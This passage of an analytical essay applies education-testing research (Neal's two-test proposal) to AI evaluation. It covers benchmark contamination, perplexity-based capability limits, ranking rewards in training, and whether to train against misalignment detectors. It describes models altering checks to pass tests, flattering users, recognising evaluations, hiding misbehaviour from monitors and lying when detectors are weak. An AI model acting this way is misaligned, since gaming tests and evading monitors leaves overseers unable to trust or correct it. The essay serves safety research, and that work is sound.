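Refusing to ship is the right response to an uninformative evaluation, but this case is weak evidence about evaluations in general. Schultzberg chose the mismatch between clarity and clicks partly to show that a precise measure can still be a poor predictor. The rule has therefore behaved sensibly on real data, but only in a case where it should refuse to ship. The evidence that it ships good changes comes from simulations, most of which assume the same normal distribution as the rule.

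### Which alignment outcomes could supply the data

For alignment, this method has an important advantage over an audit test, which can fail to detect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If past gains on a safety evaluation came mostly from better recognition of tests, they would not predict any improvement for real users, and the shipping threshold would rise until nothing qualified. But the method works only if somebody can observe the outcome for many past interventions of the same kind as the next one.

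User-reported deception is a plausible outcome to use for this check. An AI company makes many small changes to prompts, training data and filters, and for each change it can randomly assign users to the old or new version and count reports. Suppose users report deception in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that halves this rate, the company would need about 470,000 conversations with each version, which is feasible for a popular product. If users reported deception in only 1 of every 10 million conversations, the company would need about 470 million with each version, and almost no company could run a hundred such experiments. Flattery, needless refusals and coding agents that delete a failing test are also common enough to study this way.

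User reports are only a measure of deception, because people can't report deception they don't notice. A change that made a model better at lying would reduce reports. A better outcome to use would be how often specialists find deception when they thoroughly investigate a random sample of conversations and check the model's statements against records of what it did. This would be expensive. The same judge model shouldn't score both the evaluation and the live conversations, because its biases would affect both sets of scores and make the relationship between them look stronger than it is.

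Finding comparable interventions is harder. A company may have hundreds of prompt changes to learn from, but only a handful of new frontier models, each different from the last in many ways. Even neighbouring versions can differ in how their test results relate to their ordinary behaviour, as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. A relationship estimated on the older model would have predicted the newer model's behaviour poorly.

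Companies' records are also misleadingly incomplete, because companies generally don't release models that do badly on safety tests. Schultzberg shows that when a record contains only changes that passed an earlier screen, the noise correction can break down and make a squared correlation of 0.6 look like 1. A statistical fix exists, but it requires knowing exactly what the earlier screen was.

The required data can't exist for the outcomes that worry alignment researchers most, such as a model sabotaging its developers' work or escaping their control. No company could ethically run an A/B test to see which version causes more catastrophes. If the outcome has never happened under any past intervention, its variance is zero, and the formula for *R*² divides by zero. A long record of harmless changes doesn't solve this, because the dangerous intervention may be a rare one of a different kind.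 In another of Schultzberg's simulations, an unidentified fifth of the changes had a much weaker link between evaluation and outcome. The estimate of the overall squared correlation was nearly right, but 26 percent of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, when the promised maximum was 10 percent.

The nearest substitute is to plant a known fault in a model and see which remedies remove it. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking gave a discouraging result, because much of the bad behaviour in agent tasks remained after further training on chats. Researchers could repeat such experiments with many faults and remedies, and estimate how well improvement on a test predicts improvement elsewhere. A developer who relied on that estimate would still have to assume that naturally occurring faults respond to remedies as planted ones do. Doctors make a similar assumption when they expect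 a new blood pressure drug to behave like the old ones, but they have 123 trials to support it.

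## Separating the test that rewards from the test that reports

Audits and records of past interventions help an evaluator judge a measure after people have had reasons to raise it. An institution can also try to prevent some of the damage by basing rewards on one test and reporting results from another. Neal (2013) makes this case for schools in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*. Neal argues that the features that make a test good for telling the public what pupils know make it bad for motivating teachers to teach well.

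### Why a comparable test is a predictable one

Suppose fifth-grade pupils in Chicago answer 60 percent of the questions correctly on a new mathematics test in 2011, and the next year's fifth graders answer 65 percent correctly on another new test. The second group may know more mathematics, or the second test may have been easier. If the tests share no questions and nobody has tried the questions on other pupils, we can't tell from the results which is true.

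Testing agencies solve this by learning in advance how hard some of the questions are. They either repeat questions from the previous year or try out new ones on a sample of pupils. If the 2012 pupils do no better than the 2011 pupils on the repeated questions, the rise to 65 percent probably came from easier new questions. In many testing systems, a fifth or more of each year's questions come from the year before. A standard handbook that Neal quotes recommends that the repeated questions be a "mini-version of the total test", which makes the comparison more accurate but also makes last year's test an excellent guide to this year's.

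Keeping the questions secret would not solve the problem, because their style is predictable too. Most large testing programmes use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. The models assume that if one pupil finds question A harder than question B, so does every other pupil. Agencies try out questions and tend to keep those that fit this assumption, so question writers have good reason to reuse formats that pass. Agencies also give their writers detailed guidelines so that each year's test covers the curriculum in a similar way.

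Reusing test questions and formats matters little when teachers want the scores only as feedback. Once their pay or reputation depends on the scores, they may collect old papers, drill pupils on questions that could return and write practice questions in the usual formats. Neal concludes that no single system can both report achievement reliably and reward teachers well, at least with current testing methods.

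This trade-off does more harm in some cases than in others. The Indian bonus trial used the same tests for rewards and measurement, yet pupils also improved on unfamiliar questions. Self-monitoring tests are another compromise, but teachers still have a reason to coach pupils on the familiar questions.

### Effort moves towards what is measured

Neal's argument builds on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. In the model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them, or can measure them only badly. Rewarding the measured result makes the worker try harder at it but draws effort away from everything else. If the neglected work is important enough, the employer may do better with a weak reward or a flat salary.

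A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A teacher has 10 hours and spends *t* of them on teaching and *c* = 10 − *t* on coaching. Only teaching adds to the pupils' knowledge, and each further hour adds less than the one before, while coaching adds *k* points an hour to the score alone:

*G* = 10*t* − *t*²/2
*M* = *G* + *kc*.

The teacher cares about the pupils' knowledge, and also about the score in proportion to the stakes *s*, so the teacher chooses *t* to make *G* + *sM* as large as possible. The best choice satisfies

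(1 + *s*)(10 − *t*) = *sk*.

| Stakes *s* | Points per hour of coaching *k* | Hours of coaching | Knowledge *G* | Score *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 45.5 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 42 | 66 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

With no stakes, the teacher spends every hour teaching. Moderate stakes raise the score by 13.5 points and lower knowledge by 4.5, and higher stakes widen the gap between the two. The last row keeps moderate stakes but makes the test harder to coach for, and nearly all the lost knowledge returns. The example leaves out the main benefit of rewards: the teacher might work more than 10 hours or teach better, as may have happened in India. But the example does show why Neal wants to reduce *k*, the return to coaching, instead of giving up on rewards.

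### The accounting examination

Some reformers hoped that more sophisticated tests would make coaching resemble good teaching. Two groups of American states were then developing computerised tests with fewer multiple-choice questions and more tasks that required pupils to use what they knew. Neal doubted such tests would be enough, and pointed to the Uniform CPA Examination, the American licensing exam for certified public accountants. It had moved to computers in 2004, and already had simulations, written answers and questions that adapted to the candidate.

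The pass rate on the exam's Regulation section rose from a little above 40 percent in 2005 to more than 50 percent by 2010, although the section's content and format barely changed. The institute that runs the exam says its scoring holds the standard fixed, so an increase "simply means that candidates are better prepared." In 2011 the institute introduced new question formats and simulations but did not significantly change the section's content. The pass rate fell by more than 10 percent, or roughly five percentage points, then partly recovered in 2012.

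Neal thinks the simplest explanation is that test-preparation companies had learned to coach for the old format and had to start again with the new one. Tens of thousands of people take the exam every quarter, so chance can't explain changes this large, and college accounting courses probably didn't become much worse within a year. One company advertised that its software experts had made its new course mirror the new exam exactly.

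Other explanations are possible, though. The institute announced the changes to the exam's content more than a year ahead, so candidates who were nearly ready may have hurried to sit the exam in 2010, leaving a weaker group for 2011. This would also produce a high year, a low year and a partial recovery. Neal does not compare the candidates from year to year. Some people who knew the material may also have struggled with unfamiliar software, in which case the 2011 results were too low and the 2010 results may have been fairly accurate.

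The exam's other three sections fit the coaching explanation less well. They also got new formats, and new content on international accounting standards, which we might expect to make them harder. Yet the pass rate fell by only about 5 percent on two of them and by less than 1 percent on the third. Neal reasonably says the new content makes these results difficult to interpret, but it is odd that the section that changed least had the largest fall. The case makes coaching plausible on a sophisticated exam, but it is weaker evidence than the 1991 district study, in which the same pupils took both tests.

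Even if coaching explains the whole pattern, it may not have hurt the institute much. An exam that decides who enters a profession only needs to rank candidates correctly. If good accountants learn exam technique at least as easily as bad ones, coaching doesn't change the ranking, and candidates pay for their preparation courses only once. In schools, the stakes are meant to improve teaching, so every hour of coaching is a direct loss that recurs every year.

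### A test that only ranks

Neal therefore proposes two tests. The first is a conventional test with repeated or pre-tested questions and no stakes for teachers, which officials would use to report how achievement changes. The second would have new questions every year in formats nobody can predict, and officials would use it only for rewards.

The second test can't show whether pupils know more than last year's pupils did, but a reward scheme doesn't need that information. A company can promote its best salesperson without measuring sales skill on a permanent scale. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Neal and the economist Gadi Barlevy worked out how to do the same for teachers. Officials group each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year at a similar level. At the end of the year, they work out what share of that group the pupil outperformed and average the shares across the teacher's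 class. If a teacher has four pupils, who outperform 80, 60, 50 and 30 percent of their groups, the teacher's index is

(80 + 60 + 50 + 30) / 4 = 55.

If the test is much harder than intended and every pupil scores 20 points lower, the index is still 55. Question writers can therefore change the test completely from year to year.

Ranking teachers discourages coaching only because it allows the test to use fresh questions. If the test stayed predictable, a teacher could still move up by coaching when others didn't, and if all of them coached equally, they would waste the time and keep the same ranks.

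Such a test would probably measure individual pupils less reliably. Neal argues that this matters less for judging teachers, because errors tend to cancel out when officials average over many pupils, although cautious teachers might want higher pay for the added uncertainty. College professors already make a similar choice. They can reuse old questions and grade consistently, knowing that students will study the old exams, or they can write new questions every year and usually have to grade on a curve.

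The reporting test also has to stay free of stakes. In the 1991 study, publishing each school's median seems to have been enough to encourage preparation, so a reporting test is safer if, like NAEP, it produces no results for individual schools.

Field trials of pay for percentile have had encouraging but mixed results. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to different schemes. Pay for percentile raised scores more than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain, and pupils across the class benefited. In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper compared pay for percentile with a simpler scheme that paid teachers for each pupil who reached certain levels of skill. Both schemes raised scores, but the simpler one was more cost-effective. These trials compared ways of turning scores into pay. They support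 ranking as a workable incentive but do not directly test Neal's larger claim that an unpredictable test would reduce coaching.

### Large banks of questions

The economist Eric Hanushek suggested keeping a single test but drawing each year's questions at random from a very large and varied bank. With enough questions in the bank, memorising old ones would take longer than learning the subject, so teaching to the test would be the same as teaching well.

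Neal replies that the result depends on how developers fill the bank. If they try out every question and keep those that follow strict guidelines, they can compare results across years, but coaching companies will soon work out the guidelines from published tests. If they encourage unusual formats and forbid trying questions out in advance, both coaching and comparing results across years become difficult. Even with a bank of 100,000 questions, if they come in six formats, a week of practice on those formats will still raise scores. A large bank does help against leaked answers, so it is useful where leaks are the main problem.

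### Public benchmarks and private ones

AI developers face the same trade-off. A fixed public benchmark lets anyone compare this year's model with one from three years ago, but its questions and often its answers are on the internet, where developers collect training text. A model can therefore learn the answers without anyone intending it, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also deliberately train on similar questions.

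Benchmarks can also stop being useful because models' scores approach the maximum. This saturation shows only that the test has become too easy. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU results, probably because the scores had stopped rising. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. The faulty questions could also help reveal training on the test, because a model that keeps giving the official wrong answers was probably trained on the answer key.

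In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, partly because of contamination. Its researchers had found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. They had also found that many of the checks on the answers were faulty. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, but scores on the two tests can't be compared, so people who had followed progress on SWE-bench Verified had to start a new record.

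*MathArena* (2025), by Balunović and colleagues, avoids contamination by testing models on mathematics competition problems as soon as they are released. The researchers found strong signs that models had already seen problems from the 2024 edition of a well-known American competition. Their method is close to Neal's second test. Every model gets the same new problems, so the scores can be used to compare models, but a higher score in 2026 than in 2025 may only mean that the organisers wrote easier problems.

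Private tests are harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't readily compare their results. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using item response theory, a method school testing agencies also use. Anthropic built its own version from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, too few results link the internal tests to the public ones to compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's. School testing agencies create such links by repeating questions across tests. Anthropic could do the same by publishing a small set of shared tasks, but developers could then prepare for them.

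Contamination also breaks the central assumption of item response theory, that the order of difficulty is the same for every model. A model that has memorised a hard question may answer it correctly but fail several easier ones. An evaluator can look for this pattern without access to the training data, but it is only a warning sign, since models' real strengths are also uneven.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

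In late 2026, the two leading American AI companies began to argue publicly about attaching very high stakes to a single measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to each piece of text that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

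loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. The score applies to the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman supported the idea, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where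 the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, it saturates more slowly than most benchmarks, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code. Competitors can therefore hardly prepare for the test, but they can't repeat it either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into pieces in different ways and learn from different data.

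Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which rewards shape what a model does. 机器之心's Chinese account of the exchange, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

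| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Independent evidence suggests that a limit would still slow progress, though only partly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit gave those companies a reason to concentrate on whatever the limit didn't cover.

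Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on loss. Unlike a school, a developer would want its score to look worse than it should. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second objective. These could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by reporting a worse figure. To look worse on a test of general capability, a company would have to sell a weaker product, lie, or test its model with poor settings. Auditors would have a better chance of catching a lie, but they would have to run the tests themselves to prevent the use of poor settings.

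The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In an automated audit of four recent Anthropic models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interests in how any limit works, but the table above uses OpenAI's published losses and does not depend on the audit.

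Neal's argument suggests that Kaplan is right about gaming. Loss has been informative partly because researchers wanted an accurate figure for their own planning, and a limit would give them a reason to want a different one. Replacing loss with a ranking would not help, because a limit needs a fixed scale on which this year's model can be compared with a line set last year. Any measure used for a limit must therefore carry high stakes and stay comparable over time, and Neal thinks a test can't sustain both at once.

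Independent evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing the text after training ends and running the model themselves. A company then can't pick text that makes its loss look worse, though it can still alter the training. Kaplan's proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds measures of general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to distort at once, provided that the agreement treats a worrying result on any one of them as a reason to stop. If companies could average the results, they would work on whichever measure was easiest to change.

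### Ranking answers in training

A ranking-only test is useful for training a model, and developers already use something like it when raters pick the better of two answers. Some reinforcement learning methods also reward each answer according to how it compares with the model's other attempts. With such a test, the developer doesn't need to know whether today's requests are harder than yesterday's, and can keep introducing new tasks in new formats. Learning the peculiarities of one task should then be less rewarding for a model. This is a practical problem for Anthropic, which trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

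But a ranking always puts something first, even when every answer is bad. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Seven fail without cheating, and the eighth passes by altering the checks. The eighth ranks first, so training makes the model more likely to alter checks again. When every teacher in a district does badly, paying the least bad one wastes some money, but it doesn't teach the others to cheat. A developer who ranks answers therefore also needs an absolute minimum, so that an answer that breaks a rule gets no reward even if it ranks first.

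Ranking also can't correct a fault that all the answers share. Pupils in a percentile scheme come from different schools, but the eight attempts come from one model. If all eight flatter the user equally, the flattery doesn't affect their order, and training doesn't reduce it. Including answers from other models or from people would give the rater something better to prefer. This wouldn't help if the rater likes flattery, because the same bias would affect the rankings on new tasks as on old ones, and averaging over millions of comparisons wouldn't remove it.

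Ranking is therefore most useful in training when a developer keeps changing the tasks, has a trustworthy way to compare answers and rejects those below a minimum standard. Even then, the ranks can't show whether the finished model is safe enough to release, because the best of eight answers may still be a bad one. To judge that, the developer needs a test that has a fixed standard and was not used in training. Using new tasks in training may keep the model from learning that test's questions, but it does not stop the model from recognising that it is being tested.

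## Choosing whether to train on a misalignment detector or only select with it

Suppose a nearly finished model fails a developer's misalignment detector. The developer can penalise whatever the detector flags and continue training until the model passes. Or the developer can discard the model and train another one differently, keeping the detector out of training as a held-out measure. Either way the developer ends up with a model that passes, but the pass is much stronger evidence of alignment in the second case. Neal's two-test remedy for schools relies on the same distinction.

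### The arithmetic of selection

Matt MacDermott made the case for selection in March 2025 with an invented example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long post on the same question, summarises. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 10 percent of them produce an aligned one. Of the aligned models, 90 percent pass the detector, and of the misaligned models, 90 percent fail it. For 1,000 ideas the results are:

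| | Models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so selection raises the chance of an aligned model from 10 to 50 percent. Because 18 percent of models pass, the developer needs about 5.6 attempts (1/0.18) on average to get one that passes.

For training, MacDermott adds the assumption that the detector is easy to circumvent, meaning that a small change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. Training that penalises failure will probably make that small change before it produces an aligned model. If so, all 1,000 models pass, passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment is still about 10 percent. The 50 percent figure follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10 percent figure depends on a judgement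 about what training would do.

Bayes' rule gives the general result for selection:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In the example, aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass as misaligned ones (a likelihood ratio of 9), so a pass raises the odds of alignment from 1:9 to 1:1. Selection helps much less when the detector is poor and few of the ideas work. If 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, and the chance of alignment is about 2 percent. Such a detector might also be very easy to pass. If 90 percent of aligned models and 45 percent of misaligned ones passed, the developer would need only about two attempts to get a pass, and could easily mistake that quick success for good news.

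Selection is also expensive. A developer who can afford three attempts in MacDermott's example has a 55 percent chance (0.82³) of ending up with no passing model, and would be under great pressure to release one that failed. Going back to an earlier stage of training is cheaper than starting again, but if the fault was already present at that stage, the next attempt will have it too.

### When the attempts share a flaw

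MacDermott's calculation treats each attempt as independent of the others. Real training ideas come from the same few research groups and use similar data and methods, so they may well succeed or fail together.

Suppose a developer's general approach is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound, 20 percent of the ideas work, and if it is unsound, none do, so the average is still 10 percent. With a sound approach, 26 of every 100 models pass and 18 of those 26 (69 percent) are aligned. With an unsound approach, 10 of every 100 pass and none are aligned. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes therefore has about a 35 percent chance of an aligned model, rather than 50 percent, because even an unsound approach eventually produces a model that passes by chance.

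The first pass takes about four attempts on average if the approach is sound and ten if it isn't, so a long run of failures is evidence against the approach. A developer could decide in advance how many failures to accept before abandoning it. Otherwise, if the tenth attempt passes after nine failures, people will probably mistake it for a breakthrough.

### Selection also exploits errors

Selecting with a measure does not correct its existing errors. Doctors chose antiarrhythmic drugs for suppressing premature heartbeats, but those drugs also increased deaths. A company that screens many compounds on a faulty surrogate will find the ones that score well because of the fault.

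The effect of making several attempts depends on the selection rule. MacDermott's developer accepts the first model that scores above a fixed threshold, so if the attempts are independent, a pass on the tenth is as strong evidence of alignment as a pass on the first. A developer who trains ten models and releases the top scorer also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to overpay.

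They study the problem in best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a request and a reward model, trained to predict ratings, picks the one it scores highest. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as *n* grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

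Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show what decides between these patterns. Let *u* be an answer's position in the ranking by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of answers at that position. The expected quality of the best of *N* answers is

*V*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*.

As *N* grows, the weight *N* *u*^(*N*−1) shifts towards the top of the ranking. With 64 answers, about half of the weight is in the top 1 percent. More selection can therefore lower quality only if *Q* decreases somewhere, and a fault confined to the highest scores matters only once *N* is large enough to reach them.

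Such a fault can be hard to notice. Suppose 40 percent of answers in the bottom half of the ranking are correct, and 70 percent of answers in the top half are, except in the top 1 percent of the ranking, where only 20 percent are correct.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 64 | 46% |
| 256 | 24% |

Using the reward model to choose from 5 answers helps, but using it to choose from 64 is worse than picking at random. The faulty top 1 percent lowers the average quality of all the answers by only half a percentage point, so an evaluator who checked the reward model on typical answers would almost certainly miss the problem.

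Real reward models showed this fault less often than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with up to 32 answers to each request. In six of them, all involving writing code, the eighth of answers that the reward model ranked highest was worse than average. With one reward model, selection helped at first, but correctness then fell by about 6 percentage points as the number of answers rose from 2 to 32. With three others, any selection reduced correctness, and the loss at 32 answers was between 8 and 17 points.

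Gui and colleagues also tested a remedy. They used half of the data to find faulty combinations and limit *N* for them, and the other half to check the result. In the six faulty combinations, the limit improved correctness by about 9 points over always choosing from 32. Khalaf and colleagues also look for the best stopping point. But both methods need a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which developers can get for programs but not for hidden aims. The results also don't cover selection from more than 32 answers, where a rarer fault could appear.

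### Best-of-*n* compared with reinforcement learning

MacDermott's argument suggests that selection should damage a measure less than training does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides a partial test because it applied both methods to the same reward models. Under both, the score from the "gold" model that stood in for human judges rose and then fell.

The researchers described the two curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* they found

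gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning

gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

In each formula, *α* reflects the early benefit and *β* the later damage, although their values differ between the methods. At the same distance from the original model, best-of-*n* had gone further in both improving the answers and spoiling them. At the same reward-model score, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selection always does less damage than training.

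In practice, though, the number of candidates limits selection. The divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. By the same formula, choosing the best of ten finished models gives a divergence of 1.4. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by the number of candidates, since each step starts from the model the previous step produced. The researchers warn against using this divergence to compare different methods, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. MacDermott expects training to find changes of this kind.

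Later work asked how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. They then measured the best true quality that anyone could reach by optimising against each one. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

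√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. The experiments fitted the predicted dependence on *M* closely, for best-of-*n* and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. The trend also survived when about a third of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues did not actually train a language model against their reward models, so a real training run might find errors that no reweighting of existing answers could reach.

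The formula implies that when data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Developers have few confirmed examples of serious misalignment, so they have less data for building a misalignment detector than for building an ordinary reward model. If the same law holds for detectors, they can withstand only a little optimisation.

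### Revising after each failure

Most developers would respond to a failed model by reading the transcripts, forming a theory of what went wrong and changing the training method, rather than by trying another idea at random. This is sensible, but each revision uses the detector's results to shape the next model. After enough revisions, the developer has in effect trained against the detector, though slowly and by hand.

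*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who treats this as a version of the multiple comparisons problem in statistics. If a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer who makes ten independent revisions, none of which fixes the fault, has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one pass. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of attempts, so ten attempts would require a test that only 1 percent of misaligned models pass. Millidge suggests scrutinizing models more closely the more rounds of adjustment they have been through, and keeping a separate set of tests that nobody trains against. A failure on any of those tests would stop the whole process.

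The correction accounts for luck, but not for a developer learning what the detector misses. The developer learns this faster when each failure reveals more. A bare pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, so ten failed attempts reveal very little about how to satisfy the detector, while ten sets of transcripts reveal far more. A separate team could run the final test and report only the verdict, while the developers use other, expendable tests to diagnose problems. The developers would then learn less from each failure, which is a real drawback when a model takes months to train.

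A human team might revise a training method a dozen times, but AI agents can try hundreds of variations on a small model. With that many variations to choose from, selecting with the detector could become almost the same as training on it.

### The case for training on detectors

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Many researchers accept training on a model's answers but object to training on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or its internal activity. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on answers but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify with internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason and not because someone is watching.

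Nanda also questions how often training would circumvent a detector. Training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. If a model can only do a task well by evading the detector, the detector has to be very robust. But if behaving properly works equally well, the detector only has to make misbehaviour the harder option. MacDermott's example assumes that training can always easily reach a misaligned model that passes the detector, and leaves out the possibility that an aligned one is easier to reach.

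The example also assumes that the same share of training ideas work under either policy, but training on a detector might raise that share. Under either policy, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the detector's likelihood ratio, so training on the detector gives better final odds if it raises the starting odds by a larger factor than it reduces the likelihood ratio.

| Policy | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned after a pass |
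|---|---|---|---|
| Select only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Train, with no benefit | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Train, with a large benefit | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Train, with a moderate benefit and a partly working detector | 40% | 2 | 57% |

The last two policies beat selection and need fewer attempts. This could plausibly happen if the developer applies the detector early, before the model is capable enough to fool it, and the good behavior then persists.

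But a developer can't tell from the detector which of the three training rows describes the actual model. In the second and third rows, every model passes. The 60 percent figure might be correct, but only a measure that played no part in training could provide evidence for it. This is the main reason for even a developer who is optimistic about training to hold a measure back. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, calls a held-out detector the core of the issue. Schoen also worries that companies will assume a technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

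*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some detectors, and perhaps many. One reason it gives is that developers trained current models on imperfect judgements of their answers, and the models are mostly helpful and honest, although they still cheat on some tasks and oversell unfinished work. This is fair evidence that training on a measure can improve the outcome, but weaker evidence about hidden faults, because people judged the models helpful and honest largely from their behaviour.

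Training against monitors has sometimes led models to conceal misbehaviour instead of giving it up. But when FAR, an AI safety research organisation, used lie detectors in training, models lied less than 25 percent of the time if the detector caught more than about 80 percent of lies, or if training kept the model close to its honest starting point. They lied more than 85 percent of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies and training didn't keep the model close to that starting point. A developer would therefore want to know a detector's accuracy before training on it, but accuracy on known lies may not carry over to new ones.

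The post also describes ways to use a detection other than penalising the model. If a model cheats because a task has a loophole, the developer can close the loophole. The developer can also leave the flagged answers out of the training data, although in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment a model trained on filtered answers still learned to cheat. The post's preferred approach is to have a judge describe the fault in general terms, turn the description into a principle, and train the model to reason from that principle. This might teach the model something broader than how to avoid one detector. The post supports training away careless work and cheating more readily than training away scheming, and recommends that developers generally not deploy a model they catch scheming.

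### Rewards that conflict

Kaufmann and colleagues, whose abstract *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, offer a way to predict when training will make a model's chain of thought less useful to monitors. They divide the reward into one term that depends on the final output and another that depends on the chain of thought. Before training begins, a developer can classify the relationship between the two terms:

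- **Aligned:** reasoning that earns the second term also helps earn the first. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that monitoring will become easier.
- **Orthogonal:** the two terms have little to do with each other. They predict no effect on monitoring.
- **In conflict:** reasoning that earns the second term makes the first harder to earn. They predict that monitoring will become harder.

They tested this by training language models in several environments and found that conflicting rewards made the chain of thought harder to monitor. These rewards were also difficult to optimise.

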